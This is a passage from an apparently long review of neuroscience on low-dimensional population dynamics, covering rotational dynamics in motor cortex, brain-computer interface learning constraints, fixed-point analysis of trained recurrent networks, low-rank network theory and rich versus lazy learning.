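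Next they simulated 218 neurons unrelated to movement. Each neuron fired a single burst one millisecond after the previous one, and the size of the burst varied randomly between conditions. jPCA found clear rotations once the sequence of bursts started at different times in different conditions, but none when all the neurons fired simultaneously.

These results weaken one of the original controls, in which rotations disappeared from shuffled data. By default, jPCA subtracts each neuron's average response over all conditions. Lebedev and colleagues found that shuffling the conditions separately for each neuron made the conditions so similar that the subtraction left mostly noise. The shuffled data still contained the sequence, and the rotations came back when they delayed half of the shuffled conditions by 100 milliseconds.

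However, Churchland's side can also point to this subtraction in reply. Under the default settings, a sequence that was identical in every condition did not produce rotations, so Lebedev and colleagues had to add differences in timing. They showed that a sequence with such differences is enough to produce rotations, but not that the monkeys' data contain nothing else. Lebedev and colleagues report that Michaels and colleagues had found rotations in a similar simulation of direction-tuned neurons, but still valued jPCA highly. Dyer and Kording cite Lebedev's work as showing that jPCA finds rotations that do not exist. This overstates the result, because the simulated rotations always required a real sequence.

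The dynamical account also predicts more than a sequence of peaks. If one rule governs all reaches, nearly identical states with the same input should change in nearly the same way, even when they occur in different reaches. Researchers can test this with a measure called *tangling*, which is high when similar states lead to different changes. Motor cortex activity during grasping lacks the strong dynamical structure seen during reaching, so the analysis does not find this structure in every smooth recording.

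If the rotations are real, motor cortex may not generate them alone. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) used data from five monkeys trained to correct for a sudden load that displaced the arm by about three centimetres, and from two more that had done a similar task. Rotations appeared in motor cortex and also in somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position. They could therefore come from a loop that includes the arm and its sensory signals.

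The neurons do fire in a consistent order, so "artefact" is too strong a word for the rotations. But a plot of the rotations cannot show whether each state causes the next or an outside signal drives the whole sequence.

### Asking monkeys for unfamiliar activity

With a brain-computer interface, experimenters can reward an animal for producing activity that it would not normally produce. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) had two macaques use one to move a cursor to one of eight targets by changing the activity of 85 to 91 units in motor cortex. Each day, the team found ten shared patterns of activity using factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis that separates variation shared across units from noise specific to each unit. They called the ten-dimensional space of these patterns the *intrinsic manifold*. The interface converted the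 units' activity into the ten patterns, then converted those into the cursor's horizontal and vertical speed.

Once the monkey controlled the cursor well, the team changed the interface in one of two ways. An *inside-manifold* change scrambled the link between the ten patterns and the cursor. The monkey could still steer with its usual patterns if it learned what each one now did. An *outside-manifold* change scrambled the link between the units and the patterns, so the monkey needed combinations of activity it did not normally produce.

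The monkeys largely regained control after inside-manifold changes but showed little or no learning after outside-manifold ones. The difference, measured across 42 inside-manifold and 54 outside-manifold sessions, was statistically significant in each monkey (P < 10⁻⁶ and P < 10⁻³). When the original interface returned, performance briefly suffered after inside-manifold sessions, as expected if the monkeys had learned something, but not after outside-manifold sessions.

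The outside-manifold changes might have been harder for some other reason, so the team matched the two kinds for how much they initially harmed performance, how far they turned the relevant directions in state space and how much individual units would have to change their tuning. For one monkey, they also matched the number of possible scramblings, at 3,628,800 for each kind. They excluded 14 sessions in which the monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials, and ten of those were outside-manifold. If the monkeys gave up because the cursor was too hard to control, these exclusions would have made the reported difference smaller.

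This is much better evidence for a constraint in the circuit than any plot of principal components. The task rewarded activity outside the manifold, so its simplicity cannot explain why the monkeys failed to produce that activity. An artefact of the analysis cannot explain the failure either, because if the analysis had placed the manifold arbitrarily, cursor control that required activity outside it would not have been harder to learn.

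The experiment shows that there were limits on the activity the monkeys could produce, but it does not establish how many dimensions that activity had. Sadtler and colleagues chose ten dimensions for consistency. Their estimates averaged 9.8 but ranged from 4 to 16 between days, and they make no claim about the "true" dimensionality of motor cortex. Unfamiliar patterns might also be hard to produce in a population with 50 stable patterns among 90 units, so the limits are compatible with activity of fairly high dimension.

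The constraint may also be temporary. Each session lasted hours, but Sadtler and colleagues suggested that practice over several days might expand or rotate the manifold. A peer reviewer of *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* cites a 2019 study by Emily Oby and colleagues, *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning*. If the limits change with practice, they reflect the circuit's current state more than any permanent property.

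Sadtler's experiment tested which states a population can reach, but not the order in which it passes through them. Oby and colleagues tested the order in 2025. According to Pecchia's *The One-Way Paths of Neural Population Activity*, the team identified natural sequences of activity in motor cortex and challenged the animals to produce them in reverse. The animals could not, even though they could see how their activity moved the cursor and would earn a reward for success. University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) adds that the monkeys also failed when the team asked them to depart sideways from the usual path. Byron Yu, one of the researchers, describes the sequences as "obligatory on a one-to-two-hour timescale".

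The artefacts would not give the activity a preferred direction, because a random walk without drift has the same statistics forwards and backwards, and principal component analysis ignores time order. Even if rotations are only a consistent firing order, as Lebedev argues, the result suggests that this order may be a real constraint that monkeys cannot easily override. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, concludes that these dynamics may both reflect and constrain how the brain computes.

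The experiment does not show whether the constraint lies in the connections within motor cortex, in signals from other regions or in the loop between them. It also does not show that a few variables are enough to predict the activity, because a system with many variables can also have one-way paths.

In another interface experiment, Athalye and Khanna found that monkeys used the same dynamics to control different movements, which reduced the input the population needed. In their model, the dynamics help turn feedback into movement commands, so a rule that left out this outside input would be incomplete.

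### A useful summary or how circuits compute

Two principles described by Humphries help to sort these findings. The weak principle is that dimension reduction is a convenient tool, and the strong principle is that it reveals how the circuit operates. Under the strong principle, a population uses many more neurons than it has variables because individual neurons are fragile and synapses are unreliable. Its most extreme form treats the tuning of single neurons as a by-product. For example, a neuron would fire before a mouse turns left because it contributes to the population trajectory that means "left".

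The theory of task complexity supports the weak principle. It explains why a short summary of many recordings can be accurate, but the same explanation would apply to a circuit that could use many more dimensions and did not need them for the task. The random walk and the phantom oscillations show that even a convincing picture may reveal little about how the circuit works. The rotations also support the weak principle, unless further evidence shows that the state itself drives them.

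Humphries counts Sadtler's result as support for the strong principle, though he would find it more compelling if natural learning obeyed the same limits. Oby's 2025 result, which came after his essay, is closer to what the strong principle claims because it concerns how the state changes. Humphries also cites the stable correlations among head-direction cells in waking and sleep, which are hard to attribute to a task. The responses of mouse visual cortex to photographs are evidence against the strong principle, and he describes that activity as "medium-dimensional".

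Humphries suggests testing which principle holds by recording more and more neurons from one population. The number of dimensions needed to explain a fixed share of the variance should level off if the strong principle holds, and keep rising quickly if only the weak one does. But by Gao's theorem, a simple task makes the participation ratio level off whatever the circuit is like. The test would therefore be informative only if the task's cap on dimension were well above the expected dimension, and the result could still depend on how the researchers count dimensions.

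Humphries also objects that recurrent network models reproduce the cortex's low-dimensional dynamics without its variety of specialised parts. One survey of mouse cortex distinguished 117 classes of neuron, and the branches of a single neuron can perform logical operations. If the dynamics were all that mattered, it would be unclear why the brain has so many specialised parts, and counting dimensions cannot answer this objection. He concludes that both principles probably apply in the brain, so evidence for the strong principle in motor cortex or the head-direction system does not automatically extend to other circuits.

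## How trained recurrent networks are explained by low-dimensional dynamics

Researchers cannot tell from motor cortex recordings whether each state of the population causes the next, because they do not know all the connections and inputs. In an artificial recurrent network they know both, but they still have to work out how the units produce the output, because training specifies only what that output should be. Explanations in terms of a few variables have worked best in small networks of this kind. These networks are also relevant to the third premise, that training leads artificial networks to the same kind of solution as brains.

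### Finding the states where a network stops

Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, treat a trained network as an unknown dynamical system and look for landmarks in its state space. Write the network's rule as dx/dt = F(x), with any constant input included in F. They define

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed of the state at x. It is zero at a fixed point and small at a *slow point*, where the network changes very slowly.

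The method first runs the network on its task and samples the states it passes through. Starting from each sampled state, a standard optimisation routine adjusts x to reduce q while the weights stay fixed. Minimising q finds stable fixed points, fixed points that repel in every direction, and *saddles*, which attract along some directions and repel along others. Running the network leads only to the stable points, and running its equations backwards leads only to those that repel in every direction.

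The next step is to work out what happens near each point. A small displacement δ from a fixed point x* changes approximately according to

dδ/dt = F′(x*) δ

where the matrix F′(x*) holds the effect of each unit's state on every unit's rate of change. The eigenvectors of this matrix are patterns of activity that evolve independently of one another. A pattern decays if its eigenvalue has a negative real part and grows if the real part is positive. An imaginary part means that the state rotates, and its size gives the frequency. The same approximation works at a slow point, provided the leftover drift F(x*) is small enough.

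Sussillo and Barak illustrate the search with a system of two variables:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²) x₂  and  dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

Both rates are zero at (1, ½), (−1, −½) and (0, 0). At the first two points both eigenvalues are −1, so nearby states return. At the origin the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37, so the origin is a saddle. A state that starts close to the origin soon leaves along the growing direction and ends at one of the two stable points, depending on which side it started from. These three points and their eigenvectors therefore summarise how the system makes a two-way choice.

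### A network that stores three bits

Their main example is a memory task called the 3-bit flip-flop. The network has three inputs, which are usually zero but occasionally deliver a pulse of +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs has to hold the sign of the latest pulse on the matching input and ignore the other two inputs. The network must therefore be able to remember any of 2³ = 8 combinations of signs.

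Sussillo and Barak trained a randomly connected network of 1,000 units. Training adjusted only the output weights, but the outputs fed back into the network, so it also changed how the units affected one another. They then collected 600 states from trajectories that covered every possible change of memory, and minimised q from each. The searches ended at 26 distinct fixed points:

| Fixed points | Unstable directions | Role |
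|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | One for each combination of stored bits |
| 16 | 1 | Saddles on the routes between memories |
| 2 | 4 | No obvious use |

Between pulses, the network rests at one of the eight stable points that store its memories. It moves between them by way of the saddles. Each saddle has 999 stable directions, which draw in states from a large region, and one unstable direction, which sends them on to one memory or another. To check that the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak varied the pulse size from 0 to 1 for a single transition. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to the saddle, until the state crossed over and settled at the new memory.

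This gives a fairly complete account of the network. A pulse pushes the state towards a boundary, the dynamics near the saddle determine which side it ends up on, and the state stays there until the next pulse. Training produced this arrangement, which is less tidy than a designed one would be. There are 16 saddles, although only 12 pairs of memories differ by a single bit, and some pairs have more than one saddle between them.

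The first three principal components show the eight memories clearly, but the input pulses push the state along other directions. Keeping only those three components would therefore show the network's resting states but leave out part of the inputs' effect.

### Oscillations and a two-value memory

Fixed points can be informative even when the network never goes near them. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. Changing the input changes F, so they searched for fixed points separately at each input value. They found one in the middle of every oscillation, with two unstable directions and 198 stable ones. The four slowest oscillations also had a second fixed point, outside the trajectory. The imaginary part of the unstable eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases. The oscillations were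 far enough from the central fixed points that the linear approximation could have failed, but the linear term remained at least twice as large as the next term.

Another network, with 100 units, received pulses of varying size and had to output the average of the last two, so it had to store two numbers that could each take any value in a range. The ideal solution would be a plane of fixed points. The trained network had only two fixed points, but it also had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, where the state drifted so gradually that Sussillo and Barak ran simulations for 1,000 seconds to map the movement. A normal trial took about 30 seconds, so the drift hardly mattered.

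They tested this explanation by replacing the network with a set of linear rules, one for each of 2,000 slow points, and applying the rule from the nearest point at each moment. After a new pulse, these rules reproduced the network's record of that pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067 and its record of the previous pulse with an error of 0.074. This is better evidence than a plot of the sheet would be, because it tests whether the simplified rules can perform the network's task.

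Sussillo and Barak acknowledge that their tasks were "intentionally simple" and leave open whether the technique would help with higher-dimensional problems. It could become unwieldy on a flip-flop task with 20 bits, for example. The network would have more than a million memories, so a search from a few hundred states could not find them all, and a list of them would not explain the network unless someone noticed that the bits behave independently. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, apply the approach to networks that perform many tasks, where the same pieces of dynamics can serve more than one task.

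### Choosing by motion or by colour

The method became influential in neuroscience partly through a study that analysed a brain and a trained network side by side. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) showed two macaques a cloud of coloured, moving dots. A cue told the monkey whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, so the same dots could require different answers. The monkey answered with an eye movement to one of two targets.

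The researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-neuron signals in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex, mostly in separate sessions. They kept the first 12 principal components of the combined activity and used regression to find axes within them for choice, motion, colour and context. As a monkey gathered evidence, the population state moved gradually along the choice axis.

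The recordings did not fit the view, common at the time, that the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches prefrontal cortex. When the monkey was judging colour, strong motion pushed the state further along the motion axis than moderate motion did when the monkey was judging motion, yet the strong motion barely affected the monkey's answer. The choice and motion axes also kept nearly the same directions in both contexts, which ruled out two other explanations.

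Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task, with noisy inputs for motion and colour, two context inputs and one output. Its activity resembled the monkeys' in the main respects, so they searched the network for fixed points. In each context they found a row of fixed points that formed an approximate *line attractor*, a line along which the state can rest anywhere. Evidence moved the state along the line, and a stable point at each end corresponded to one of the two choices.

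To see how the network ignored irrelevant evidence, consider its linearised rule near the line, dδ/dt = Mδ. Along the line itself nothing changes, so if ρ is the line's direction, Mρ = 0. There is also a direction s, which Mante and colleagues call the *selection vector*, for which sᵀM = 0. While the state relaxes after a pulse of input, s · δ stays constant, because its rate of change is sᵀMδ = 0. All the other patterns die away. A pulse that initially displaces the state by b therefore leaves it displaced along the line by

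(s · b) / (s · ρ)

times ρ. For example, let the line point along (1, 0), and let a pulse of motion displace the state by (1, 1). If s is (1, 1) when motion is relevant, the final displacement is 2. If s is (1, −1) when colour is relevant, the final displacement is 0. The pulse at first moves the state equally far along the line in both contexts, but the relaxation that follows doubles the movement in one and cancels it in the other. In the trained network, the selection vector turned with context in this way, while the line kept roughly the same direction.

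The brain and the network did not match completely. Motion and colour signals faded in the monkeys before the dots disappeared, but persisted in the network. In one monkey, colour produced activity much like that for a choice, so early filtering remained possible in that animal. Part of the agreement came from the network's design. The researchers fed in both inputs at full strength regardless of context, so the irrelevant input was bound to reach the network undiminished.

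Later analyses make the mechanism even less certain. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) found two mechanisms that fitted monkey prefrontal responses equally well. In one, the recurrent dynamics change with context, while in the other they stay the same and context subtly alters the inputs. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) found that an early phase of steady accumulation is followed by rotation, which a line attractor alone does not explain. The trained network supplied a mechanism few people would have thought of, but the recordings do not show that the monkeys used it.

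### Muscle commands and the value of a match

A second comparison is more informative because it includes networks that failed to match the brain. Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues (2015), in *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution*, trained networks of 300 units to reproduce the muscle activity of two monkeys making 27 kinds of reach. Each network received a "hold" signal, whose removal started the movement, and a constant input that depended on the upcoming reach. The researchers then compared the networks' activity with recordings from the same monkeys' motor cortex, which the networks had not been trained to reproduce.

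For each monkey, the researchers trained one network with penalties for large weights, high firing rates and complicated dynamics, and another without penalties. Both reproduced the muscle activity equally well, with errors of 7% for one monkey and 3% for the other, but only the penalised network's activity resembled the monkey's neural activity. In the first monkey, a purely rotational rule accounted for 60% of the moment-to-moment change in the neural data, 61% in the penalised network and 35% in the unpenalised one. The researchers also looked for the weighted combinations of neurons and of network units that were most strongly correlated. The average correlation over the ten best pairs was 0.74 for the penalised network and between 0.49 and 0.59 for four alternatives, which included an untrained network and models tuned to the hand's movement.

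Fixed-point analysis explained the difference. Once the hold signal ended, the penalised network had a single fixed point, and the state rotated around it in the same direction for every reach. The unpenalised network had very many approximate fixed points and no comparably simple mechanism. Sussillo and colleagues conclude that the simple solution is "not inevitable".

A match between the brain and the network supports a shared mechanism only to the extent that it would have been less likely without one. If every network able to produce these muscle signals had to rotate in this way, finding rotations in both would show only that both can produce the signals, which was already known. The unpenalised network shows that the task did not force the rotations to match, so the match is more persuasive. By contrast, a shared low dimension is weak evidence in a short, smooth task, because Gao's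 theorem caps the dimension for any system.

The match between the networks and the brain is still limited evidence for the third premise. Training on the task was not enough to produce the brain-like solution. The researchers also had to choose penalties, one of them designed to encourage simple dynamics. Penalised networks were much less sensitive to noise in their inputs and to changes in their weights, so simple dynamics might benefit a brain in similar ways. But the match may then arise more because both have smooth, robust activity than because they share a detailed mechanism. The researchers also derived the reach-specific inputs from the monkeys' neural activity during preparation, so the networks' starting state already resembled the brain's.

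*Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* describes networks trained to generate the muscle activity of monkeys cycling at different speeds. The networks' solutions took a consistent form, which yielded predictions about motor cortex. Recordings during the same task agreed with those predictions, and network activity accounted for the activity of single neurons better than muscle activity did.

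### From N equations to a few

In these examples, researchers trained a network and then discovered that its dynamics were low-dimensional. There is also a class of networks, including the ring of switching units described earlier, whose dynamics must be low-dimensional because of the structure of their weights.

Take N units with inputs x_i and outputs φ(x_i), where φ is an S-shaped function such as tanh, and one external signal u(t) that reaches unit i with weight I_i:

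dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j J_ij φ(x_j) + I_i u(t)

Suppose the weight matrix J has rank R, so that R pairs of patterns are enough to build it:

J_ij = (1/N) [m_i⁽¹⁾ n_j⁽¹⁾ + … + m_i⁽ᴿ⁾ n_j⁽ᴿ⁾]

The sum over j then needs only R quantities, each shared by the whole network:

s_r = (1/N) Σ_j n_j⁽ʳ⁾ φ(x_j)

Unit i receives the mixture m_i⁽¹⁾ s₁ + … + m_i⁽ᴿ⁾ s_R. As on the ring, activity dies away outside the directions m⁽¹⁾ to m⁽ᴿ⁾ and I, which leaves

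x_i = κ₁ m_i⁽¹⁾ + … + κ_R m_i⁽ᴿ⁾ + v I_i

Substituting this into the original equation gives

dκ_r/dt = −κ_r + s_r  and  dv/dt = −v + u(t)

Since the κ's and v determine every x_j, they also determine every s_r, so the N equations reduce to R equations plus one for each input. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* that this holds for a network of any size, whatever the values in the patterns.

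A rank-one network shows how much simpler this can be. Let each m_i be +1 or −1, let n_i = 2m_i, and leave out the external signal. Then the whole network, whether it has ten units or ten million, obeys

dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh κ

The fixed points are 0 and about ±1.92. Zero is unstable and the other two are stable, so the network can store one bit. For small κ, tanh κ is close to κ, so activity grows away from zero only if the average of m_i n_i exceeds 1. This average, the *overlap* of the two patterns, is a property of the weights, so here one can predict the memory without running the network.

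Real connections are unlikely to be this orderly. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, therefore studied networks whose weights are the sum of a low-rank part and a random part. With a rank-one structure and one external input, the average trajectory still lies in the plane of m and I, and simulations confirmed that the two leading principal components lie there too. The random part adds activity in the other N − 2 directions, so the reduction to a few variables is no longer exact. This activity grows as the random weights get stronger. If they dominate completely, the structured component disappears, only high-dimensional chaos remains, and the reduction fails.

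Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic also designed networks for four tasks and found that rank two was enough for choosing evidence according to context. They point out that several older ways of building recurrent networks amount to adding a low-rank part to the weights. In the flip-flop network, for example, three outputs fed back into 1,000 randomly connected units, so training added a rank-three part to the weights.

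### When the units also have to form groups

A network's rank limits how many variables its dynamics have, but not how complicated those dynamics can be. Beiran and colleagues prove that a network of rank R can approximate practically any R-dimensional dynamical system within a bounded region, provided its units fall into enough *subpopulations*. A subpopulation is a group of units whose weights come from the same bell-shaped distribution. If all the units belong to one subpopulation, the network can have at most two stable fixed points, whatever its rank. A low-rank network with the flip-flop's eight memories would therefore need more than one subpopulation.

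The task of choosing by context shows what the subpopulations do. A unit's *gain* is the slope φ′ at its current input, which is high in the steep middle of the S-shaped curve and close to zero on the flat ends. In the simplest case, with weights centred on zero, an input's effect on a latent variable is proportional to the average gain of the units that carry that input. With only one subpopulation, the same average gain applies to motion and colour, so a context signal can strengthen or weaken both inputs together but cannot favour one. With two subpopulations, one carrying mainly motion and the other mainly colour, the context signal can block either subpopulation's contribution by pushing its units onto the flat part of the curve.

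Linearising a rank-one network gives a matrix with entries m_i n_j φ′(x_j)/N, minus 1 on the diagonal. The slow direction is m in every context. The selection vector has entries n_j φ′(x_j), so it changes direction whenever context changes the gains φ′(x_j) of some units more than others. One latent variable and two groups of units can therefore produce the fixed choice axis and context-dependent selection vector that Mante and colleagues found in their trained network.

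The result also makes it harder to separate Hopfieldian from Sherringtonian explanations. The variable κ describes how the state moves, but explaining why irrelevant evidence does not move it requires specifying which units belong to which group.

### Fitting a low-rank network to recorded activity

Most trained networks have full-rank weight matrices, and the brain's weights are unknown. In *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022) address both problems by fitting a low-rank network to activity. Their method, LINT, assigns one model unit to each recorded unit and adjusts the patterns m, n and I until the model's firing rates match the recorded ones. Repeating the fit at several ranks shows how many latent variables are needed to reproduce the activity.

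The researchers first fitted models to simulated networks whose weights they knew. The models reproduced the trajectories well (R² of 0.91 to 0.98 on four tasks), but their weights correlated with the true ones at only 0.39 to 0.57. Even an excellent fit to activity leaves much of the wiring undetermined, because parts of n that do not overlap with m or I have no effect, so many different weight matrices produce the same trajectories. When the researchers removed those parts, the correlation rose to at least 0.93 on three tasks and to 0.63 on the fourth.

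Valente and colleagues then studied full-rank networks trained without restriction. For the context task, a rank-one model reproduced the trajectories and, when connected to the original output weights, performed the task. A task that required comparing two stimuli across a delay needed a rank-two model. Cutting the trained weight matrix down to its leading patterns worked much worse, and needed rank four or five to do as well on the context task. The rank of a trained network's weights can therefore be much higher than the number of variables the network uses.

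The most convincing test involved silencing units. In the rank-one model of the context task, the researchers identified two subpopulations that the context signals affected in opposite ways. Silencing either one impaired the model's performance in only one context. Silencing the corresponding units in the original network caused the same selective failures, even though the two groups were not visible in that network's weights. The rank-one model had therefore predicted the effect of an intervention that was not used to fit it.

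Both tasks lend themselves to low-dimensional solutions, so Valente and colleagues also used one that demands more memory. The network received a series of +1s and −1s and had to report the one that came K steps before the end. The rank that LINT needed, and with it the number of latent variables, rose roughly in proportion to K. They argue that storing K bits should take a rank of at least K. But by Beiran's theorem, a single latent variable could in principle store them as 2ᴷ separate values, so the result is better evidence of what training tends to produce than of the minimum rank the task requires.

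Rank-one models fitted to the prefrontal recordings from Mante's two monkeys reached an R² of 0.66 and 0.57 on conditions left out of the fitting, and higher ranks added little. The researchers had processed the data heavily, averaging over trials, keeping 12 principal components and subtracting the activity common to all conditions. They also assumed that the recorded area generates the choice rather than receiving it from elsewhere. One latent variable, together with the inputs, thus captures more than half of the variance in the task-dependent part of the activity.

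### Dimensions in trained networks and in a zebrafish

If trained networks were good models of whole populations of neurons, the two should have similar intrinsic dimensions. Fadanni, Gasparotto and colleagues (2024) compared them in *Intrinsic dimension of neural activity*, using the same kind of geometric estimator for both. Recurrent networks trained on a set of simple stimulus-response tasks had an intrinsic dimension below 5, even with noise. Activity in the brain of a zebrafish larva making a common visual-motor response had a dimension above 20, although this task was also simple. The researchers warn against naive comparisons and suggest that neural data contain sources of variability that simple networks lack.

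The gap is not surprising, since a trained network only performs its task, while a fish's brain also controls posture, arousal and much else. Activity related to these other functions would raise the estimated dimensionality even if the response itself depended on only a few variables. To test whether it does, researchers would have to separate the activity that drives the response from the rest, which is far easier in an artificial network, where they can silence any unit.

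## Whether a large network must solve a simple task in few dimensions

Trained recurrent networks usually perform simple tasks with low-dimensional activity. This may be because the tasks cannot be solved any other way, or because training rarely produces the other solutions. The difference matters for the third premise, that training leads artificial networks to the same kind of solution as brains. If no other solution exists, researchers can infer low-dimensional activity in networks they haven't examined. Otherwise, the inference is safe only for networks trained similarly to those already studied.

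### A task sets a minimum, not a maximum

If a network's outputs are weighted sums of its units' activity, and the task has K outputs that vary independently, the activity must span at least K dimensions, because fewer than K signals cannot produce K independent sums. The 3-bit flip-flop task has three independent outputs, so it needs at least three dimensions.

The task sets no corresponding maximum. To see why, take any network that performs the task and call its state x_A. Add a second group of units, with state x_B, that interact with one another but exchange no signals with the first group, and give them all a readout weight of zero:

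dx_A/dt = f_A(x_A, u),  dx_B/dt = f_B(x_B),  y = r · x_A + 0 · x_B

The output y does not change. If the second group has a thousand units in a chaotic state, it can add up to a thousand dimensions to the activity, and the task does not affect how many.

Qian and Pehlevan had to deal with this possibility in their 2025 work on the simplicity bias, where they trained networks to have activity unlike that of a reference network. Under several standard measures of similarity, a network could have done this trivially by copying the reference solution in some units and adding irrelevant activity in the rest. They chose a measure that does not count a network as different just because it has this extra activity.

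The argument is compatible with the theorem of Gao and colleagues, which caps the participation ratio for a given task. The cap also depends on how quickly the units' activity changes, so adding fast activity raises it. The theorem also applies to activity averaged over trials, and chaotic activity that differed from trial to trial would largely cancel in the average.

A defender of the third premise could fairly object that the padding in this example is not part of the solution, since the network would work just as well without it. But in other high-dimensional solutions, every unit contributes to the output.

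### A memory that runs along a chain

*Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues, 2025) describes such a solution for a simple memory task, the *leaky integrator*. The network receives a fluctuating signal u(t) and must output a running total in which older inputs gradually fade. A brief pulse of input should produce the output e^(−c⋆t), where c⋆ is the rate of forgetting.

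One unit is enough. Without input, a unit's activity decays at rate 1. If the unit excites itself with weight 1 − c⋆, then

dx/dt = −x + (1 − c⋆)x + u = −c⋆x + u

and its activity is the required total. With c⋆ = 0.2, the memory lasts five times as long as it would without the self-excitation.

The high-dimensional solution uses N units in a row and no self-excitation. The input reaches only the first unit, which excites the second, which excites the third, and so on, always with weight w. After a pulse, the activity of unit k + 1 is

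x_(k+1)(t) = e^(−t) (wt)^k / k!

This peaks at time k, so a bump of activity passes down the chain and never returns. The readout gives each unit a weight chosen so that the successive bumps add up to a slow decay. With the best weights, the squared error is

(1/(2c⋆)) × [(1 − c⋆)/(1 + c⋆)]^(2N)

Each extra unit multiplies the error by 4/9 when c⋆ = 0.2. The error is 2.5 if the output stays at zero, about 0.00075 with ten units, and below 10⁻¹⁶ with 50.

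The chain's weight matrix has rank N − 1. No unit's time course is a weighted sum of the others', so the activity fills all N dimensions. Even the participation ratio, which gives little weight to minor dimensions, grows without limit as N increases. If w = 1 and the input is random noise, the ratio is roughly √(2N/π), or about 6 for 50 units and 25 for 1,000. The same task therefore has an exact solution with one latent variable and nearly perfect solutions with arbitrarily many.

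### Small starting weights and rich learning

Bordelon and colleagues designed the chain by hand. Most of their paper is about what happens when a network learns the task by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Leaving out scaling constants, their network is

dx/dt = −x + Wx + p u(t),  y = r · x

where p holds the read-in weights, r the read-out weights and W the recurrent weights. All of them start as random numbers, and σ sets their typical size.

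Because the network is linear, the eigenvalues of W determine how long it can retain an input. A pattern of activity with eigenvalue μ decays at rate 1 − μ, so the one-dimensional solution needs an eigenvalue of 1 − c⋆. In a large network, the initial eigenvalues fill a disc of radius σ around zero.

If σ is small, the recurrent weights hardly matter at first. Early training changes the weights according to

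dp/ds ∝ r,  dr/ds ∝ p,  dW/ds ∝ r pᵀ

where s is training time. The sum p + r grows exponentially while the difference p − r shrinks, so the read-in and read-out weights come to point in the same direction. The recurrent weights build up a single pattern along that direction, and eventually one eigenvalue leaves the disc. The smaller the starting weights, the longer this takes.

From then on, all further changes lie along the shared direction. The response to a pulse is g²e^(−ct), where g is the strength of both the read-in and the read-out, and 1 − c is the eigenvalue that left the disc. The squared error depends only on these two numbers:

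L(g, c) = g⁴/(2c) − 2g²/(c + c⋆) + 1/(2c⋆)

It reaches zero at g = 1 and c = c⋆. A network of 250 units has 63,000 weights, but two variables are enough to describe this phase of its training. In a simulation of such a network with σ = 0.2 and c⋆ = 0.2, one eigenvalue left the disc and moved to its target of 0.8, closely following the predicted path.

The variables g and c describe how the network learns, not how its activity changes during the task. The trained network's activity has one latent variable, its position along the shared direction, so the network uses the one-unit solution spread over 250 units. The activity was already close to one-dimensional at the start of training, because weak recurrent weights barely spread the input beyond the read-in direction, so training did not have to compress high-dimensional activity.

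This is an example of *rich learning*, in which training reshapes a network's internal dynamics.

### Large starting weights and lazy learning

Larger random weights give a network slow patterns before it has learned anything. With σ = 0.98, the disc of eigenvalues reaches almost to 1, and the slowest patterns decay at a rate of only about 0.02. Training can then produce the required memory by mixing timescales that are already present, while the recurrent weights barely move. This is *lazy learning*. (In this model σ must stay below 1, or the initial activity would grow without limit.)

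Bordelon and colleagues work out when lazy learning can succeed in a very large network. If training changes only the readout, the random network effectively supplies it with the time courses

σ^(n+1) tⁿ e^(−t) / n!  for n = 0, 1, 2, …

and the target can be written as

e^(−c⋆t) = e^(−t) Σ (1 − c⋆)ⁿ tⁿ / n!

To match the target, the nth time course needs the coefficient (1 − c⋆)ⁿ/σ^(n+1). The squares of these coefficients have a finite sum only if 1 − c⋆ is smaller in size than σ, which means

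1 − σ < c⋆ < 1 + σ

The same threshold applies when training changes all the weights. Small changes are enough only if the eigenvalue that the task needs already lies inside the disc. If it lies outside, the network has to reshape its recurrent weights.

In a run with σ = 0.98 and c⋆ = 0.3, the target eigenvalue of 0.7 was inside the disc, and none of the eigenvalues visibly moved during training. The different target in the run with σ = 0.2, which was 0.8, does not explain the contrast, because both targets lie inside the larger disc and outside the smaller one.

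Changing the size of the starting weights can therefore change how many dimensions the final dynamics occupy, even if the target stays the same. Bordelon and colleagues conclude that the structure of these tasks "does not enforce the emergence of low-dimensional recurrent dynamics". They attribute the low-dimensional solutions to the interaction between the task and the bias of gradient descent from random starting weights.

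These results come from linear networks with random input and effectively unlimited training data. Slightly harder tasks complicate the analysis. A network needs a pair of eigenvalues to learn a decaying oscillation, and the reduced description grows from two variables to eight. With very small starting weights, the two eigenvalues emerge one after the other, collide and move off together. With a target made of three timescales, the eigenvalues collided and separated repeatedly, and Bordelon and colleagues could not describe their paths analytically. Training can therefore reach a low-dimensional solution by a complicated path.

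### Low-rank changes to full-rank weights

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, looked for a similar tendency in nonlinear networks. They trained networks of 256 units on a two-bit flip-flop, the task of choosing evidence by context and a comparison of two pulses separated by a delay. They wrote the final weights as

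W = W₀ + ΔW

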